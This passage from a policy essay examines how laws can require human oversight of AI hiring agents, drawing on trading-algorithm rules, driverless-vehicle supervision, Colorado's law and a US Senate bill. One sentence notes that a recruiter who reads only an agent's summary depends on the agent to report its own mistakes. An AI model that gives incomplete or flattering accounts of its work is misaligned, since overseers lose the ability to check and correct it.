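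Weak enforcement makes this worse, because a firm can interpret a vague duty however it likes until an official objects. Even with a three-part definition to apply, New York City's regulator missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found. An official who is reluctant to challenge an employer over how much weight it gave a score will be even more reluctant to argue about what counts as fair consideration.

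### Principles first, rules later

A regulator can change its approach over time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and making them more specific as regulators learn what works. At first, a developer might have to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". It could submit a safety case before releasing a model, and officials might even work permanently in its offices.

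Schuett and colleagues would make some requirements specific from the start, such as what information a developer must report about a model, because a regulator can already list it. They would keep requirements to prevent misuse more abstract because the best techniques keep changing. They would apply the same caution to voluntary standards, which can also become too specific too early.

Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

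- the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly
- many safety practices are still immature
- developers are best placed to improve those practices
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest
- regulators lack expertise and information
- regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules
- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

If some of these are wrong, rules may be the better starting point. The fourth could support either side, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, since a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts and moving towards principles later.

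The argument is persuasive for the companies it is about, a handful of developers worth billions. It is much weaker for firms that only use hiring agents. These firms are too numerous for officials to supervise closely, most aren't especially good at inventing safeguards, and small ones can't easily absorb the cost of uncertainty. A crude rule, such as a daily limit on how many rejections one recruiter may approve, might help them more than several years of principles would. Lawmakers could then use principles for companies that build the models and rules for those that deploy them.

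### How definitions of autonomy age

A threshold of ten messages sent without approval might separate simple tools from independent agents while most agents work for a few minutes at a time. Once agents routinely run for days, nearly all of them will pass it within hours, and a law meant for unusually independent agents will also cover simple ones, such as an agent that books meeting rooms.

Teams of agents cause the opposite problem. The firm could use one agent to read applications, another to rank them and a third to send emails. If the law treats each agent as a separate system, the ranking agent sends no messages and the email agent makes no decisions. If it treats them as one system, lawmakers have to say where the team ends, which is difficult when one agent hands background checks to another company's agent.

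Levels based on the user's role have a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues describe the user's role in relation to a single agent, but a recruiter might approve the plans of one agent that directs 50 others. The recruiter would be an approver for the first agent and, at best, an observer for the rest.

The right level for a compute threshold can drift down or up, depending on what lawmakers want it to cover. If better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> two years later. Lawmakers who wanted to keep covering that ability would then have to lower the threshold to a ninth of its original level. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below 10<sup>26</sup> operations suggests that this downward drift is real. But if lawmakers want to cover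 only the most capable models, and developers keep training larger ones, they may have to raise the threshold.

A broad definition should last longer, as the Howey test has. A test based on whose choices determine the outcome would work for one agent or for 50, but people would argue again over how to apply it to each new arrangement.

### How human functions age

A duty to review is practical only while people can keep up with the agent. Suppose applicants start using their own agents, and the firm receives 10,000 applications for the same 50 interviews. Reading the 9,950 rejected applications at three minutes each would take 497.5 hours, or more than twelve 40-hour weeks. The review law would still be clear, but hardly any employer would pay for the time needed to follow it.

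Longer tasks also make each review harder. A recruiter can check a rejection against a two-page CV. If the agent spent a week on phone interviews, reference checks and sample exercises, the recruiter would have to review all of that to know whether the rejection was fair. Reading only the agent's summary would be quicker, but the recruiter would then be relying on the agent to report its own mistakes.

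A duty to stop an agent has a different problem, because stopping it may not end or undo the effects of what it has done. An agent halted while moving applicants' records between databases could leave half in each. If it has already sent the shortlist to an outside firm's agent, switching it off will not bring the shortlist back. Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly accounts for this by requiring a halt in a "safe state". That requirement can still apply as technology changes because engineers have to work out what a safe state is for each system.

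Some human functions depend less on an agent's speed or design. Someone can decide in advance what an agent may do, and someone can answer for the result, whether the agent works for a minute or a month. Hacker and Holweg's list of forbidden acts should last for the same reason. But these duties would not ensure that anyone reads the nurse's application. The functions that protect individual applicants most directly also become the most expensive as agents get faster.

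When a definition of autonomy goes out of date, agents can fall outside it without anyone telling the regulator. When a required human function becomes impractical, the firm still has the duty and must hire more people, ask lawmakers for relief or fake compliance. Hiring and lobbying make the problem visible. Faking compliance can hide it for a long time, as Cigna's doctors show, but an inspector can still check the firm against the duty.

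### Four ways to keep a law up to date

A legislature can delegate power to change particular parts of a law. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold and amend the list of high-risk uses, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a set period. It has no similar power to rewrite Article 14, which requires human oversight, so the EU can update the triggers for its rules faster than it can update the oversight duty. The Commission also has to be willing to use its power, and it has so far left the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

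Agency rules can fill in both halves of a law. Colorado's attorney general adopted final rules six months after the governor signed the current law in May 2026. That was quick, and the public had a chance to comment, but so did employers who wanted a narrower trigger. An agency can update a statute, but it can also weaken it, as New York City's regulator did when it narrowed "substantially assist" to three situations.

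Technical standards leave the details to committees of engineers and other specialists. Under the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a firm meets the Act's requirements if it follows an official European standard that covers them. Standards suit questions that few legislators could answer, such as how to halt a team of agents safely. But companies supply many of the experts, and agreement can take years.

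An expiry date gives lawmakers a deadline for revisiting a question, but the effect of missing it depends on what expires. Colorado's new law usually gives a firm 60 days to fix a violation. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), that grace period ends on 1 January 2030 unless legislators renew it, so inaction makes the law stricter. If the whole law expired instead, a deadlocked legislature would leave applicants without its protections. Lawmakers could apply Colorado's approach to the ten-message threshold by letting it expire after two years while keeping a broader definition in place.

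### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado passed its first AI law in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026. Legislators later postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The Senate passed the replacement 34 to 1, and the governor signed it 13 days after it was introduced. It takes effect in January 2027, more than two and a half years after the original law passed.

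| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | AI that makes an important decision or is a "substantial factor" in one | Technology whose output "materially influences" such a decision |
| **Preventing discrimination** | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No new duty of care, but older discrimination laws apply |
| **Deployer's paperwork** | A risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments | Notices, explanations and three years of records |
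| **Human review** | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

Legislators rewrote both the trigger and the duties, but they cut the duties more. Governor Jared Polis had complained about the compliance burden when he signed the 2024 act. President Trump also criticised the act's ban on algorithmic discrimination in his executive order of December 2025. The broad trigger caused some trouble too, because combined with heavy duties it made the law expensive for many firms. Employers were still arguing about the trigger in the fight over the 2026 rules, after the duties had become lighter.

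Changes in AI agents do not seem to have been the main cause. The 2024 act never took effect, so how well it would have adapted is unknown. Its history is better evidence that a law can become politically unsustainable before technology makes it outdated. Both versions included human review, perhaps because the limits on it keep firms' costs low.

### The EU's missing standards

The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them, and the duties for hiring agents now start in December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

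When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited late technical standards and member states that had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act. It had requested the standards from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. Companies knew that a person had to be able to oversee a high-risk system, but they lacked agreed technical details on how to make that possible. Many had also lobbied for a delay, citing cost and competitiveness, so the missing standards were probably not the only reason for it.

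Most of the trouble therefore came from the duties, although the Commission was also late with guidance on which systems count as high-risk. In Kaplow's terms, legislators wrote a standard and relied on specialists to turn it into something closer to a rule before anyone had to obey it. That was a reasonable plan for a changing technology, but the legislators had fixed the starting date without knowing how long the specialists would take. As a result, job applicants in Europe must wait another 16 months before Article 14 requires that someone be able to stop the agent.

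## Rules that combine a trigger with required human functions

One could argue that lawmakers don't have to choose between defining autonomy and requiring human functions, because a rule needs both a trigger and a duty. The EU AI Act, for example, combines a list of high-risk uses with the human oversight required by Article 14. On this view, lawmakers should draft both parts well instead of arguing about which matters more.

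A combined law can still have the weaknesses of both halves. An applicant gets a proper review only if the law covers the firm and the recruiter reads the file. Suppose 80 percent of the firms that use hiring agents accept that the law covers them, and half of those have recruiters who read the files. Then only 40 percent of the firms give applicants a proper review (0.8 × 0.5). Lawmakers might add workload limits and tests that raise the share of covered firms with proper reviews to 80 percent. But if the extra cost leads more firms to try to avoid the law and coverage falls to 50 percent, the result is again 40 percent.

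A worse problem arises when the trigger and the duty depend on the same fact. Suppose a law covers systems that reject applicants without a person's approval, and requires a person to approve each rejection. A firm whose recruiter clicks "approve all" can claim the law doesn't cover its system, so an inspector has no right to ask whether the recruiter read anything.

Four existing rules and one American bill combine the two halves in different ways.

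| | Trigger | What people must do | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU algorithmic trading rules** | An algorithm sets any part of an order, such as its price | Authorise the algorithm, monitor it and be able to cancel its orders | The investment firm |
| **US market access rule** | A broker-dealer can send orders to an exchange or lets a customer do so | Control the limits on orders, review them yearly and certify them | The broker-dealer and its chief executive |
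| **US registration rule** | A person has primary responsibility for designing a trading algorithm, or supervises that work | Pass an exam and register | That person and their employer |
| **German law on driverless vehicles** | A vehicle can drive without a driver in an approved area | Approve unusual manoeuvres and switch the vehicle off if necessary | The vehicle's keeper and the technical supervisor |
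| **AI AGENT Act (bill)** | A user has authorised an agent to deal with a large online platform | Grant the authority, and be able to withdraw it | Mainly the agent's provider |

### Trading algorithms in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The law firm Macfarlanes points out that the definition also requires "limited or no human intervention". That phrase gives firms an obvious way to avoid the definition, by having a trader authorise each order before it goes to the exchange.

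ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, rejected this argument in a briefing for national supervisors. A trader's approval doesn't change the fact that an algorithm chose the price. The definition excludes a system only if it determines none of the order's features, as when it just passes orders to an exchange. It also excludes software that tells a trader about an opportunity, provided no algorithm then carries out the trade. By the same reasoning, a hiring agent that chose the 950 people to reject would still be covered by the law, however many times the recruiter clicked.

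The briefing is not binding, and a court might give the phrase "limited or no human intervention" more weight. ESMA's reading also makes the trigger very broad. ESMA says professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, so the definition no longer singles out an unusual group of firms, and the rules' effect depends mostly on the duties they impose.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out those duties. Before a firm uses a new algorithm to execute orders, a person designated by senior management must authorise it, and the firm must set limits on the price, value and number of orders. Nobody has to approve each order, which would be impossible at the speed of modern trading. While the algorithm runs, the trader in charge and a risk team that doesn't answer to that trader must both monitor it, and alerts must come within five seconds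 of a problem. The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm that buys its software from someone else remains fully responsible.

Such controls stopped only part of a mistaken order in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell sharply for a few minutes, especially in the Nordic countries. The trader had seen a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. British regulators, whose rules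 on algorithmic trading come from the EU's, fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

The warning was useless, the automatic limit stopped more than half of the basket, and cancelling the order stopped nearly all of the rest. Cancelling worked because most of the shares were still unsold. Similarly, a stop button on a hiring agent works only before the rejections are sent.

After that crash, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed firms' controls and found them "not always robust". ESMA now expects "hard blocks" that traders can't override on their own. Traders also must not get round a block by splitting an order, and firms have to check the total as well as each part. ESMA similarly warns that many small changes to an algorithm can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. A vendor that updates its hiring agent every week could avoid a retesting rule in the same way.

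### American brokers and the people who design algorithms

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, does not define automation. It applies to any broker-dealer that can send orders to an exchange or lets a customer do so. Before then, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name without checking their orders first, a practice known as naked access. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that naked access accounted for 38 percent of US share trading.

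The rule ended naked access by requiring the broker to keep the controls on orders under its "direct and exclusive control", with few exceptions. The broker must also review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule is triggered by access to the exchange, so a broker can't avoid it by renaming its software, and it can't give up that access and stay in business. The exchange also knows who has access, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on firms to identify themselves. This trigger is hard to copy for hiring because employers need no such access to reject applicants.

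A trigger that firms can't avoid doesn't guarantee that their staff will respond correctly. In the summer of 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, a large American broker, copied new code to only seven of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, old code on the eighth server began sending erroneous orders. Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers.

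The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. Knight had people who could intervene, but it lacked adequate procedures for deciding what to do in such an emergency. A law that requires someone to be able to stop an agent should therefore also require the firm to decide in advance when that person must stop it, and to rehearse doing so.

Since January 2017, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, has also required employees to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithm for trading shares, or if they supervise that work day to day. They must pass an exam, mostly on trading rules. A junior programmer who only writes code to a lead developer's design does not have to register.

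If a firm buys its algorithm from a vendor whose programmers don't work for a broker, FINRA expects the employee who monitors the algorithm's performance to register instead. The rule ensures that somebody at the firm knows the law and can lose their registration for breaking it. There is little public evidence on whether the rule has improved algorithms, and an exam on trading rules would not have revealed that Knight had failed to update one of its servers.

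### Germany's technical supervisor

Since July 2021, German law has allowed vehicles to drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel, in areas the authorities have approved. The trigger is a technical definition, under which the vehicle must be able to do all the driving in its area without a driver and must have certain equipment, including what it needs to bring itself to a safe stop. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that operates it, must ensure that a technical supervisor is available. The supervisor must be a human with the technical qualifications set out in a 2022 ordinance.

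The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. If a lorry has broken down and the only way past is across a solid white line, the vehicle stops safely, proposes crossing the line and sends the supervisor the information needed to judge whether that is safe. The supervisor approves or refuses the manoeuvre. They must also switch off the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. This division of labour is sensible because the vehicle is already in a safe state when it needs the supervisor, so a slow response delays the journey rather than causing a crash.

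The law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. If each vehicle needed help twice an hour for two minutes each time, 15 vehicles would take up all of one supervisor's time. Germany approved few driverless vehicles in the law's first years (one early approval was for an automated parking system at Stuttgart airport), so there is little evidence on how supervisors perform.

The incentives are the most useful part of the German design. Ordinary traffic law requires a driver, and the definition describes the conditions for operating without one. A company could stay outside the definition by keeping a driver in the seat, much as Tesla stays outside California's rules, but it would then have to pay the driver. Companies that want to save those wages therefore have to show that their vehicles meet the definition. Lawmakers could treat hiring the same way by requiring a person to decide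 every rejection unless the firm has an approved system and a qualified supervisor.

### The AI AGENT Act and authority a user can withdraw

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would apply to an agent because of the authority a user has given it. The June discussion draft would let people appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. The user must have expressly authorised the agent to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". For example, a shopper might let an agent spend up to $100 a week on groceries and cancel the permission at any time. The draft's definition does not mention planning or autonomy, although The Regulatory Review's account of the bill does.

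The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense and would have to record its actions in real time. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. No contract could waive these duties. The shopper would set the limits and withdraw the authority if something went wrong, so nobody would have to review each basket of groceries.

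Read literally, the definition of a custodial user agent excludes agents with vague or irrevocable authority, so they escape the duties although they are probably more dangerous. The draft compensates by giving registered agents a right of access to the platforms, which gives providers, like German vehicle operators, a reason to qualify. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and deal with the platform "as" the user. A provider that took this route would give up the right of access, and platforms might block its agent, but it would lose very little if they couldn't detect the agent.

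It may also be hard to show that an agent stayed within its authority. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that reliable records of what an agent did and why are not yet technically possible, and that the bill also needs new standards for withdrawing consent. The bill also doesn't specify who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that is much more expensive than expected. The draft holds the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agent, and a single bad booking would not qualify.

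Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate commerce committee. No vote has been reported since. Its prospects look poor. A Republican objection blocked a Warner bill on AI safety around the start of October (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*, 2026). Like the Clarity Act, the AI AGENT Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

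### Three versions of a law for the hiring agent

Here is one human duty that could go with several triggers:

> Before a firm rejects an applicant, a trained employee with authority to overrule the AI system must read the application and decide. No employee may decide more than 160 applications a day. An outside auditor must test these employees with planted errors. The firm bears this duty whether it built or bought the system.

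The cap allows three minutes for each application over an eight-hour day. At that pace, reading all 950 costs the firm the same £1,425 as before, at £30 an hour. The three triggers are:

- **Autonomy level:** The duty applies if the system operates at level 4 or 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an approver or an observer.
- **Effect on the applicant:** The duty applies if the system's score, ranking or recommendation affects whether the firm rejects the applicant.
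- **Authority to act:** The duty applies if the firm has given the system permission to reject applicants or send them rejections.

The hiring agent that works overnight meets all three. But the firm would rather not pay £1,425 for each job, and its lawyer can suggest a way to avoid each version.

| Trigger | Cheapest escape | Cost per job | Saving per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy level** | Drop to level 3: the recruiter spends 15 minutes answering the agent's questions about the job, accepts its ranking and sends the rejections | £7.50 | £1,417.50 |
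| **Effect on the applicant** | Have the agent write summaries without ranking anyone, and have the recruiter read all 1,000 at a minute each | £500 | £925 |
| **Authority to act** | Remove the agent's permission to send email, and have the recruiter send its 950 drafts in one batch, which takes a minute | £0.50 | £1,424.50 |

The authority trigger is the easiest to escape here because the harm comes from the ranking, and the agent needs no special permission to rank people. The trigger would work much better for an agent that runs a payroll, because a firm that escaped the law by taking away the agent's permission to transfer money would also remove most of the danger. The same is true of permission to delete a database or sign a contract, so a list of acts that no agent may perform suits those cases.

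The effect trigger, like Colorado's similar test, is the hardest to escape, and under it a person at least looks at a summary of every application. That wouldn't help the nurse whose second page went missing before the agent wrote her summary, but it is better than having a person handle 950 applicants with one click.

An anti-avoidance clause could close the two cheap escapes. The AI AGENT Act draft has a useful model, although it is aimed at platforms. It forbids them to change their interfaces with the "purpose, or substantial effect" of unreasonably denying access to authorised agents. For hiring, the clause might read:

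> The duty also applies to any arrangement whose purpose or substantial effect is to let an AI system determine whom a firm rejects without a person reading the applications. All the systems a firm uses to fill one job count as one system.

Like the economic substance test in American tax law, this clause covers an arrangement that fails on either purpose or effect. The regulator would have to prove only that the agent's ranking still determined the result and that nobody read the files, not why the firm removed the email permission. The clause's second sentence stops the firm from dividing the work among several agents, much as ESMA stops traders from slicing orders.

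The clause would probably not cover the unranked summaries, since a person does choose, unless the summaries arrived "in order of relevance". It would cover firms that moved to level 3 or to batch sending, but only because it applies when the agent's output determined the rejection, which is close to the effect trigger. A firm at level 3 could no longer tell from its level that it was outside the law, and that certainty was the main reason for using levels. The level might still help inspectors decide which firms to visit first.

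Under the autonomy and authority versions, the firm would next have the recruiter glance at each file for ten seconds and claim that a person had read it. That costs about £79 a job and saves £1,346. If the regulator caught one such firm in fifty, the penalty would have to exceed roughly £67,000 a job, or £71 for each rejected applicant, to make this unprofitable. Colorado's maximum of $20,000 per violation is far higher than the amount needed per applicant, so a penalty could be large enough to deter the firm.

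Catching even one in fifty would be harder, because a firm that thinks the law doesn't apply to it has no reason to log how long each file was open or to let an auditor plant errors. A duty to keep logs, like a duty to file an annual report modelled on tax returns, would therefore have to cover employers that deny the review duty applies to them.

The effect trigger would also cover many small employers. A café that used an AI tool to rank 12 applicants for one job would have to read 11 applications before rejecting them, which would take 33 minutes and cost £16.50. The burden is modest, and many café owners would read the applications anyway. An outside audit would cost far more, so lawmakers might require audits only for firms that reject more than, say, 500 applicants a year. A large company could then avoid audits by dividing its hiring among subsidiaries that each rejected no more than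 500, so the law would have to count rejections across the corporate group.
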